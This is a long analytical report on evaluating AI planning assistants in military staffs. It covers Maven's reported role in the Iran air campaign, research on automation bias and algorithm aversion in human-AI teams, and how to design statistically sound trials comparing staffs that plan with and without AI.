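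Most of the other evidence concerns targeting. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose by 89% from month to month during the air campaign. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the system can draft possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war. The public therefore knows that staffs used Maven heavily, but not which plans it drafted or how much officers changed them. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* repeats a Washington Post claim, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

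US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts this at ten times what was possible before Maven. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and months of preparation. A staff could have approved much of the first day's list long before the war, so the number of strikes doesn't show how many decisions it made that day.

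*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Sensors, networks and procedures also changed in those 19 years, so the difference may not be due to Maven alone. The paper describes what AI could do for ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions if units' data were accessible, but it gives no measured results for these uses.

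In some tasks, speed is an improvement by itself. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, cites a general who credits AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot flying towards a missile launcher benefits from getting this information sooner. Choosing targets faster is not an improvement by itself, because the choice can still be wrong.

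The first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts it at over 170 people. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon hadn't released its findings by late November. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much Maven contributed. American forces also made such mistakes before they had these tools, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

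One disaster isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the total number of mistakes could rise even if the rate fell. If AI let a staff strike ten times as many targets and halved the share that were mistakes, the staff would still make five times as many mistakes. Judging the staff's decisions would require the error rate, the total number of mistakes, and how much each strike contributed to the aims of the war.

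That contribution is disputed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. Axios reported that he told the Pentagon and the White House in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. But in November Iran was still attacking US forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He may be right, but the disappointing outcome doesn't show that AI made the plans worse, because political leaders chose the war and its aims, and a staff without AI might have planned the same campaign more slowly.

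### NATO headquarters

NATO has published even less about results. By the end of November 2026, everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, had access to Maven. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that Colonel Arnel David, who leads the rollout, also ran NATO's first AI wargaming experiment of its kind at Oxford Brookes University, but it includes no findings from the experiment. Ruitenberg's (2026) *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* reports that France has built its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier, and planned to test AI-supported command in a NATO exercise in June.

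David said that senior commanders support Maven but that many officers of his rank would rather stick with PowerPoint, which he called dangerous. Their reluctance could be algorithm aversion, habit, or a reasonable response to a new system with no published evidence that it improves their plans.

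## When does AI advice make a team worse?

An officer can harm a plan by accepting wrong advice from an AI planning assistant or by rejecting correct advice. Air defence crews have worked with automated advice for decades and have made both mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which a Patriot missile system's automatic identification failed, established practice favoured the automatic settings, and three people died. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026).

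Advice can also do harm without misleading anyone. CAE's participants, for example, read suggestions and missed new threats. But most research is about whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

### How can a team do worse than its better member?

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose a staff has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bridge can carry a loaded fuel truck. Without AI, the staff would get 70 right. An AI planning assistant gets 80 right, and the staff responds to its answers like this:

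| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice (80)** | 68 | 12 |
| **Wrong advice (20)** | 10 | 10 |

The officers reject 12 of the AI's 80 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 15%, and accept 10 of its 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 50%. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, so the team gets 68 + 10 = 78 right. That is better than the staff alone but worse than the AI alone, which gets 80, because the officers reject more right answers than wrong ones.

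In general, if the AI is right a share *a* of the time, over-reliance is *o* and under-reliance is *u*, the team's score is

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

The team beats the AI only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *au*, meaning the wrong answers it catches must outnumber the right ones it rejects. This becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI were right 95 times out of 100 and the officers caught half its mistakes, they would gain two or three answers, and rejecting three of the 95 right ones would cancel the gain. Beating the AI is harder still on many planning questions, because an officer who rejects a bad route can choose another bad one.

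A team's overall score doesn't reveal how well it uses advice, a problem that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes. Compare the staff above with a more trusting one:

| | Sceptical staff | Trusting staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance** | 50% | 90% |
| **Under-reliance** | 15% | 5% |
| **Score when the AI is right 80% of the time** | 78 | 78 |
| **Score when the AI is right 50% of the time** | 67.5 | 52.5 |

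The two staffs look equally good until the AI gets worse, perhaps because the enemy has planted false reports. Both then score below the 70 they would have scored alone, but the trusting staff scores much lower. This difference doesn't show up in an exercise where the AI works well, so evaluators need to record both rates and include some wrong advice.

The rates don't show why people accepted or rejected advice, either. Automation bias means accepting advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong, so officers who had no way to check the advice weren't necessarily biased. Algorithm aversion means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The Vincennes crew might have rejected the same report from a human, in which case they weren't showing algorithm aversion.

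### What do the pooled experiments show?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To make results from different tasks comparable, the paper expresses every difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' g.

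On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the human and the AI was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39), so there was no complementarity.

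For a planning staff, the comparison with people alone is closer to the gain, A − U, because armies don't intend to hand the whole decision to software. The comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone shows whether people's involvement improved the answers. It is slightly biased against the combination, because choosing the higher of two scores after measuring them tends to favor the one that benefited from luck.

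The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the pattern:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

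Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to trust the AI, while people who are barely better than chance can't tell its good advice from its bad. This is plausible, but part of the pattern arises simply because a weaker AI makes more mistakes for people to catch.

They also found that combinations lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between given options but gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something. Staff work includes both, because officers write courses of action and then recommend one. The difference between the two results probably isn't due to chance, but the gain on creative tasks came from only 34 results and could be. It is therefore too early to conclude that AI helps officers write courses of action but harms their choice between them.

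Almost none of those experiments used current language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap with those from 2024, so the shortfall hasn't clearly grown, but better models haven't removed it.

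Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, and the agents may have made mistakes that the researchers missed when they checked 30 papers per stage. Smaller studies also tended to report larger benefits, so the 0.53 may be too high. The pooled figures mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and don't measure how AI affects the skills people keep.

Some teams do well with AI advice even though teams fall short on average. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether legal cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who hasn't responded. People with an AI assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone. They accepted some wrong advice but caught most of it, and they gained more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice. A military staff does similar work when it goes through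 an order requirement by requirement, checking for specific limits and tasks.

### Can better advice leave a team no better?

People may check less when they know that the AI is usually right. Suppose an assistant is right 80 times out of 100 and the officers check every answer. They accept 78 of the right answers and catch 12 of the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 90. The army then buys an assistant that is right 90 times out of 100, and the officers start accepting everything it recommends, so they still score 90. If they had kept checking as carefully, they would have scored about 94. If the new assistant had been right only 88 times and they had still accepted everything, they would have scored 88, which is lower than with the old assistant.

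Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested how the quality of AI advice affects people's judgment. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. The applications used data from an OECD survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so the recruiters' judgments of that ability could be checked. The recruiters were randomly assigned a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and they knew which kind they had. Those with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically.

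Dell'Acqua's explanation is that checking takes effort, so people check only when they are unsure enough. In his model, if the effort of a check is equivalent to a tenth of what a correct decision is worth to someone, that person stops checking once the AI's advice makes one answer at least 90% likely. This can be a reasonable trade-off for a recruiter. On a planning staff, the officer who saves the effort may not be the one who carries out the plan, so the army may want far more checking than a tired officer would choose to do.

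The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who could improve on weak advice but did worse than novices when the advice was very good. Seniority may therefore not protect a military staff from the same effect. An army could keep the better assistant and find a way to ensure that staff still check its advice, so the result doesn't mean it should buy a worse one.

The drop in effort also seems to vary between tasks. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each one was. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on accuracy. The larger problem was that they gave the AI's estimates too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in what they already knew. When the AI was very confident, people would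 have been right more often if they had followed it.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it was best to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave uncertain cases to people. A second round of the experiment supported this. Showing the AI's estimate to the people handling the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The experiment used GPT-4o, but the researchers estimate that with a model from mid-2026, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly better than AI alone.

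### How did the public and West Point cadets respond to advice?

The largest test of these biases on a military task is a survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, who recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants compared an aircraft's features with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then had either seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, which were partly hidden.

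After most answers, participants received advice and could change their answers. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the survey described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomly assigned the type of adviser, its description, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and had to keep their first answer.

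Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The rate varied with a score for their knowledge of AI, how much they had heard about it and their experience using it. With AI advice, people with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time, those with middling scores 25% and those with the highest 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

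Switching isn't necessarily a bias, though, because changing a wrong answer to a right one is sensible. Some direct evidence supports the researchers' interpretation. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that helped rather than hurt rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But about three quarters of participants scored below 0.31 for AI background, and the highest score was 0.86, so the estimates for real experts rest on few people.

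Self-confidence also affected whether people took the advice. Those who had got every practice aircraft right switched their answer on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. People were not averse to machines in general. They followed the human adviser more often than the AI when the survey described both as extensively tested, but followed the AI more often when both were still in testing.

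In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, offered a tiny bonus in course points, and got 236 complete responses. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Their main test used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

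The cadets followed wrong AI advice much less often than the public did. The researchers estimate that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3%), after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI. The real difference may be larger, because only people whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one, and the cadets probably had more opportunities to do so. They averaged 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public.

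The evidence for algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But they count 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, roughly 524 (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions). The trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as averse. Comparing AI advice with human advice is a better test, and cadets followed both about equally often.

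It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, had volunteered, and may have cared more about a military task. They answered three years after the public did, by which time chatbots had become part of everyday life. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay doesn't matter because the task was the same. However, people's experience of AI mistakes had changed in that time.

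Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers treat this as well-placed confidence, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had read, but the "extensively tested" advice was no more accurate than the rest. A supplier's description of its product could mislead a planning staff that responds to it as strongly.

### Does an aircraft-recognition task predict what a staff would do?

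Because they used random assignment, these surveys are fairly strong evidence of how people respond to a single piece of advice they can check. A planning staff's situation differs in several ways, most of which probably make over-reliance more likely.

The most important difference is that participants had to answer before they saw the advice, while an officer who starts from an AI draft often has no answer of his own to defend. He may also be unable to check the draft as participants could check the advice, by comparing three features with a picture in ten seconds. To find out whether a recommended crossing works, he needs the fuel figures, the scouts' reports and perhaps an engineer.

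The surveys also measured only what people did with wrong advice, not what they did when the adviser failed to mention something, a limit Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the language models' failures on MA-Bench were omissions, so the surveys don't cover the type of mistake a staff would meet most often. If the adviser left out the soft riverbank, for example, an officer would have no recommendation about it to accept or reject.

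Military staffs differ from survey participants in other ways that could reduce over-reliance. A staff has several officers who can challenge each other, hours instead of seconds to decide, and far more at stake. It may also learn a particular tool's weaknesses over months. But groups don't always help, as the wargame team that fixated on Donovan's flawed plan showed.

The cadets' result is therefore encouraging about how future lieutenants handle simple, checkable advice, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a brigade staff would accept a flawed course of action. Repeating the survey with mid-career officers, as Kahn and colleagues propose, would show whether age and experience matter, but it would still test responses to simple advice rather than to a proposed course of action.

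### What happened when a computer suggested a route first?

An experiment from the early 1990s comes closer to planning. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program.

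In the first version, pilots sketched routes themselves and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. In the second, they could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set, such as avoiding turbulence. In the third, the computer also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began. Every pilot worked through the same four cases.

On a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer chose the one it recommended, which passed just north of a storm. Of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes, only two chose that route, and six chose routes further from the storm. Four of these ten explored routes both north and south of the storm in detail, but none of the other 20 pilots did. The computer's route was acceptable, so the narrower search did no harm this time.

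Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. Pilots who sketched a route had to choose it one leg at a time, so they zoomed in, saw how close the next leg came to the storm and wondered whether the forecast was right. Pilots given a finished route looked at it on a national map, where it seemed fine.

The case designed to expose the computer's weakness was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The program treated the forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. One of the ten sketchers chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who saw it automatically. With groups this small, a gap at least as large as the one between one and four would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

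Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's suggestion automatically also explored an alternative in detail, so most didn't accept the bad route blindly. But several rejected the western route because of turbulence near the end, then returned to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. A staff could likewise reject its own plan for one visible fault and fall back on an AI plan whose faults it hadn't looked for.

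Pilots who sketched routes without computer suggestions avoided the computer's mistakes but made more of their own. In another case, four of the ten sketchers turned south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with suggestions went north. On the way to San Antonio, one sketcher flew around the whole storm and used 24% more fuel than the reasonable western route required.

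### Which remedies work?

A common remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, this can reduce over-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* notes that it takes more effort. A staff that wrote a full mission analysis first would use up the time the assistant was meant to save. The officers could instead write down a few important judgements, such as the main risk and the weakest assumption, before opening the AI's draft.

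Trying to make people think harder about an AI's work can worsen their judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of doing this with AI-written plans and drafts. With one that focused on assumptions, participants' odds of correctly judging whether the work contained errors were 55% lower than with no intervention. If 70% would have judged correctly without it, about 51% would with it.

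Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI advice. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. Teams with middling skill at answering questions balanced accepting and rejecting advice best, while some stronger teams rejected too much and some weaker ones accepted too much.

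A staff might therefore want more than one AI opinion. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that on two prediction tasks, people with three AI advisers were right three or four percentage points more often than people with one, but people with five did no better than people with three. In most versions of the experiment, receiving advice also raised participants' average confidence, however many advisers they had. Several agents built on the same language model could easily repeat the same mistake, so their agreement should reassure a commander less than agreement between independent sources.

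#### Stated confidence

If an assistant reported how sure it was of each answer, officers could focus on checking the doubtful ones. The evidence that this helps is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that reporting confidence had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. The review in *Human-AI Complementarity* concludes that numerical confidence doesn't reliably help people judge when to trust AI and can increase over-reliance, though expressing doubt in words may work better.

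In the fact-checking experiment, however, people who had to make every decision themselves were significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's probability. A simple signal with three levels, such as red, yellow and green, worked about as well as an exact number. But the researchers had made sure the probabilities were accurate, so about 70% of the statements the AI rated 70% likely to be true were in fact true. A developer can do this for factual questions with known answers. It is much harder for a whole course of action, because staffs rarely carry out enough similar plans to learn whether those rated 70% likely to succeed do so about 70% of the time.

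#### Showing reasons

Studies disagree about whether it helps when AI explains its advice. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, while the 2026 update found that AI helped people more when it gave them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites several experiments in which explanations made people accept more advice without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

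These findings can all be true. Suppose an explanation makes a staff accept ten percentage points more of all advice, right or wrong. If the AI is right 80 times out of 100, the staff gains eight right answers and loses two, so it scores six points higher without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI is right only 30 times out of 100, the same explanation lowers the staff's score by four points. So even if explanations help on average in experiments with good AI, that doesn't show they protect people from bad AI.

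The way an AI explains its advice also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes research on disinformation in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. Contrastive explanations, which explain why the AI chose one answer over another, reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the features that made people trust an explanation differed from those that predicted a correct answer. A staff would probably benefit more from a link to the relevant paragraph in the division's order, which it can check, than from a persuasive argument for the recommended option.

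#### Dividing the work

Giving people and AI different parts of a task avoids some of these problems, because people don't have to judge a finished answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. The paper treats this difference as evidence of over-reliance. The difference alone is weak evidence, since right answers should help more than wrong ones, but people who saw a wrong answer also adopted it more than half the time. The difference didn't appear when people answered sub-questions without seeing the model's answers.

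The pooled evidence also suggests that dividing the work between people and AI helps, but it isn't conclusive. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had divided the work in advance, too few to show a benefit. In the 2026 update, teams that divided the work did better when compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

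At the river, the AI could extract every limit from the order and calculate fuel for both routes, while the officers worked out what could go wrong at each crossing without seeing an AI recommendation. The officers would still have to check the limits, but they could compare each one with the order instead of judging a complete plan.

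## What would a fair comparison look like?

To find out whether such a division of work produces better plans, an army would have to compare staffs that use it with staffs that don't. The studies described so far tested individuals or a handful of staffs. A convincing trial would need far more staffs, which is one of the main reasons sound comparisons are rare.

### How many staffs would a trial need?

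Ten officers who write one plan together produce one score, so comparing a staff of ten that plans with AI to another that plans without it gives the army two results, not twenty. A single outstanding operations officer could account for the difference.

Scoring each officer separately provides less information than scoring the same number of unrelated people, because officers on the same staff have sat through the same briefings. If researchers ask them what should make the commander abandon the ford crossing, for example, their answers will be similar. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each staff and ρ measures how alike its members' scores are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' scores) to 1 (identical). With ten officers per staff and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 100 officers provide about as much information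 as 18 unrelated people.

The number of staffs needed also depends on the size of the gain relative to the ordinary differences between staffs. Researchers express this as *d*, the gain divided by the standard deviation of the staffs' scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the AI adds 5, *d* is 0.5, conventionally a medium effect.

A trial should normally have 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real gain of the expected size four times out of five. It should also report a difference only one time in 20 when there is none. To meet both standards, the gain must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical chance error in the measured difference. With *n* staffs in each group, the standard error is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so

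*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* ≈ 16/*d*²

| Gain (*d*) | Staffs per group | Places for officers, at ten per staff |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 400 | 8,000 |
| **0.5** | 64 | 1,280 |
| **0.8** | 25 | 500 |
| **1.0** | 16 | 320 |

These figures cover only two groups and don't include any staffs added to measure the denied score. With ten staffs in each group, a trial could reliably detect only a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations, or 13 points in this example. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help. A significant gain in such a trial is probably an overestimate, because only an unusually large measured gain would reach significance.

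### Can each staff plan both ways?

In a crossover design, each staff plans once with AI and once without it, which removes permanent differences between staffs from the comparison. The American tests of ICCES and RAID used this design. The total number of staffs needed falls to about 16(1 − *r*)/*d*², where *r* is the correlation between a staff's two scores. If *r* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.5, 32 staffs are needed instead of 128, although each has to plan twice.

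The second plan is usually better because the staff has had practice. Suppose AI adds five points and practice adds six:

| Order | First plan | Second plan | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without AI, then with it** | 60 | 71 | +11 |
| **With AI, then without it** | 65 | 66 | −1 |

If every staff had planned without AI first, as the battle managers did in DASH-1, the gain would have looked like 11 points. When half the staffs start with AI and half start without it, the average gain is the correct figure of five points. The researchers also need two scenarios of similar difficulty, each used equally often with and without AI.

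Balancing the order doesn't remove carry-over, which occurs when using AI first changes how a staff later plans without it. Suppose the officers who started with AI did less of the thinking and gained only two points from practice. Their second plan would score 62 instead of 66, the difference for that order would be +3, and the average would rise to seven. That average would overstate the AI's benefit by two points because the officers learned less while using it. If they had instead learned a useful method from working with the AI, and their second plan had scored 70, the average would fall to three and understate the benefit.

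A longer break between the two plans might reduce fatigue, but officers can't unlearn a skill or quickly regain one they have lost. Crossover designs therefore work best in short trials with officers who are new to a tool. As a check, researchers can compare only the first plans, since nothing has carried over yet, but that comparison has less statistical power.

To measure the effect of months of training with AI, an army needs separate groups of staffs, one that trains with the assistant and one that trains without it. It can make the groups smaller by first scoring every staff on planning without AI, then randomly assigning half to the assistant and adjusting for the starting scores in the analysis. This multiplies the required number of staffs by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between starting and final scores. If *r* is 0.7, each group needs 33 staffs instead of 64.

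Staff colleges are probably the most practical place for such a trial, because they already run the same exercises with parallel groups of students. But a college that could supply 16 staffs a year would need more than four years to supply 66, so several colleges would have to run the same trial at once.

### The Central Bank of Ireland's experiment

A civilian trial shows how much of this is possible in an ordinary workplace. In *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) tested 143 employees of Ireland's central bank. They pre-registered the trial by publicly recording their measures and planned analysis beforehand. Without pre-registration, researchers can measure many things and report whichever looks best. Even if an AI has no effect, testing ten independent measures gives a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

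Participants chose between answering questions about an insurance company's annual report and analysing a large set of insurance data. Everyone first did a shorter task without AI. For the main task, the researchers randomly gave half a tool built on GPT-4o, while the others used ordinary software to work with either a PDF of the report or an Excel file with summary tables. Graders didn't know who had used AI.

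| Average result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Report, quality (0–4)** | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| **Report, time** | 33 min | 50 min |
| **Data, score out of 40** | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| **Data, time** | 33.5 min | 32.5 min |

In one bank's trial, people with AI answered questions about a report faster and 17% better, but they scored 12% lower on a data task and saved no time on it. If the bank had tested only the first task, it would have concluded that AI helps with office work in general. A military planning staff also does both kinds of work when it reads orders and calculates fuel and movement times, so a trial should score the two separately. Current models would probably do better on the data task.

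Fitzpatrick and colleagues openly report faults in their trial that an army could easily repeat. Two of the questions about the report could be answered with "yes" or "no". A third of the control group wrote only that for one question, and a quarter did for the other, which earned them 0 or 1 out of 4. Fewer than 5% of the AI group did this, because their tool wrote longer answers. Some of the gain therefore came from the wording of the questions, and blind grading couldn't prevent that. The measured gain also shrinks from 17% to about 12% after allowing for participants' backgrounds and first scores.

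On the first data task, 49 of 67 people got full marks, so it was too easy to show who was better at the start. Participants timed themselves, and about a quarter dropped out. The AI tools also failed for up to three hours at a time during the week of the trial, with unknown effects. In a military trial, observers should record such failures, because a staff using the tool would experience them too.

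The bank needed only 143 people because each worked alone and had a separate score. The same trial with ten-officer staffs would take 1,430.

### What should the control group have?

Ideally, the two groups differ only in whether they have the AI planning assistant. They should have the same number of officers with similar experience, unlike the groups in the Fort Leavenworth trial that compared a staff of 14 with a pair using AI. If an army wants to know whether six officers with AI can replace ten without it, it also needs a third group of six without AI, to check whether six would have been enough anyway.

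Both groups should also have the same deadline, with observers recording when each plan is ready and how a staff that finishes early uses the remaining time. The clock should include any time spent preparing data for the assistant. If the supplier's engineers clean the spreadsheets before the trial, as they did in DASH, the control group should get the clean spreadsheets too. Clean data would help any staff, so otherwise the AI would get credit for the engineers' work.

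The control group should have good ordinary software, such as a shared digital map, document search and spreadsheets that calculate fuel. For a specialised product like Thunderforge, a comparison with staffs that use the general chatbots on GenAI.mil may be more useful. An army could make both comparisons, but each additional group would need another 64 staffs to detect a medium effect.

Training is harder to equalise. If one group spends 40 hours learning to use the assistant, the other should spend 40 extra hours practising planning by hand, because practice alone improves a staff's planning. The AI group also needs enough experience to get past the beginner's stage, so researchers could give it short practice problems and start the trial once its scores stop rising.

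In the United States it may soon be difficult to find officers for the control group. Measuring the unaided score requires staffs that trained without AI, but more than half of the Pentagon's personnel had used GenAI.mil by September 2026. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered a funding review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. A trial with an AI group and a control group should pass that review, but an exercise in which staffs only practise planning by hand might not. A control group would come from those staffs, so any army that wants an unaided score should measure it soon.

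### Realistic staffs, scenarios and enemies

Students and civilians are easier to recruit than experienced staffs, but AI may help them more. In the Irish trial, people in the weaker half on the first report task improved by 0.74 points on the harder second task with AI and by 0.14 without it. Scores in the stronger half fell by 0.39 points with AI and by 0.67 without it. AI therefore added about 0.6 points for the weaker half and 0.3 for the stronger half. Chance could explain part of this difference, but a trial with students could easily overstate the benefit to a staff with 15 years' experience. Armies could use students to compare interfaces and training methods, then test the best version on a smaller number of experienced staffs.

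The scenario can also favour the AI. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of Operation Husky and may include any training scenario that an army has put online, so the model could recall what happened instead of working it out. The safest choice is an unpublished, invented crisis. Setting it on real terrain keeps the test fair to the AI, because in a war the model could legitimately use what its training data contained about a real river. Researchers should also write a new scenario for each round, since the supplier may be able to see whatever staffs type into its system.

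The US Department of Defense applies a similar principle. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI, requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The set must include situations unlike those in the training data, as well as misleading or erroneous inputs.

Finally, a plan that works against a scripted enemy may fail against one who reacts. The RAID experiments avoided this problem by using human opponents. The opponents should also play several rounds, because staffs that use the same model may produce similar plans, and an enemy could learn to predict them. But free play adds luck to the scores, so the comparison needs more staffs. A reasonable compromise is to have experts grade every plan blind and to play out a random sample against human opponents. The same opponents should face both groups without knowing which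 one used AI.

### Do the Pentagon's test rules cover planning assistants?

The manual requires testers to evaluate people and AI as a team. They measure accuracy, response time and workload. They also assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether users notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. These would be good measures for a planning staff, but calculating any gain from the system would also require measuring staffs that work without it.

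But the manual as issued in December 2024 excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore doesn't apply to most of the assistants staffs now use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, also leaves generative AI to future editions.

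The armed services don't share a standard of evidence either. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service decides for itself which statistical methods are valid and how large a sample must be. One service needn't accept, or even review, another's test of the same model. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to write department-wide standards and testing procedures for AI models, with a deadline of June 2026. A shared standard would make it much easier to combine trials from several colleges.

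### How long does a result stay valid?

Staffs may receive a different version of an assistant from the one tested in a trial. The Department of War's strategy requires suppliers to make new models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. According to Courtney, approving software for a military network usually takes three to six months or more, so even the existing security checks are too slow to meet that deadline. A trial of 66 staffs would take longer than those checks.

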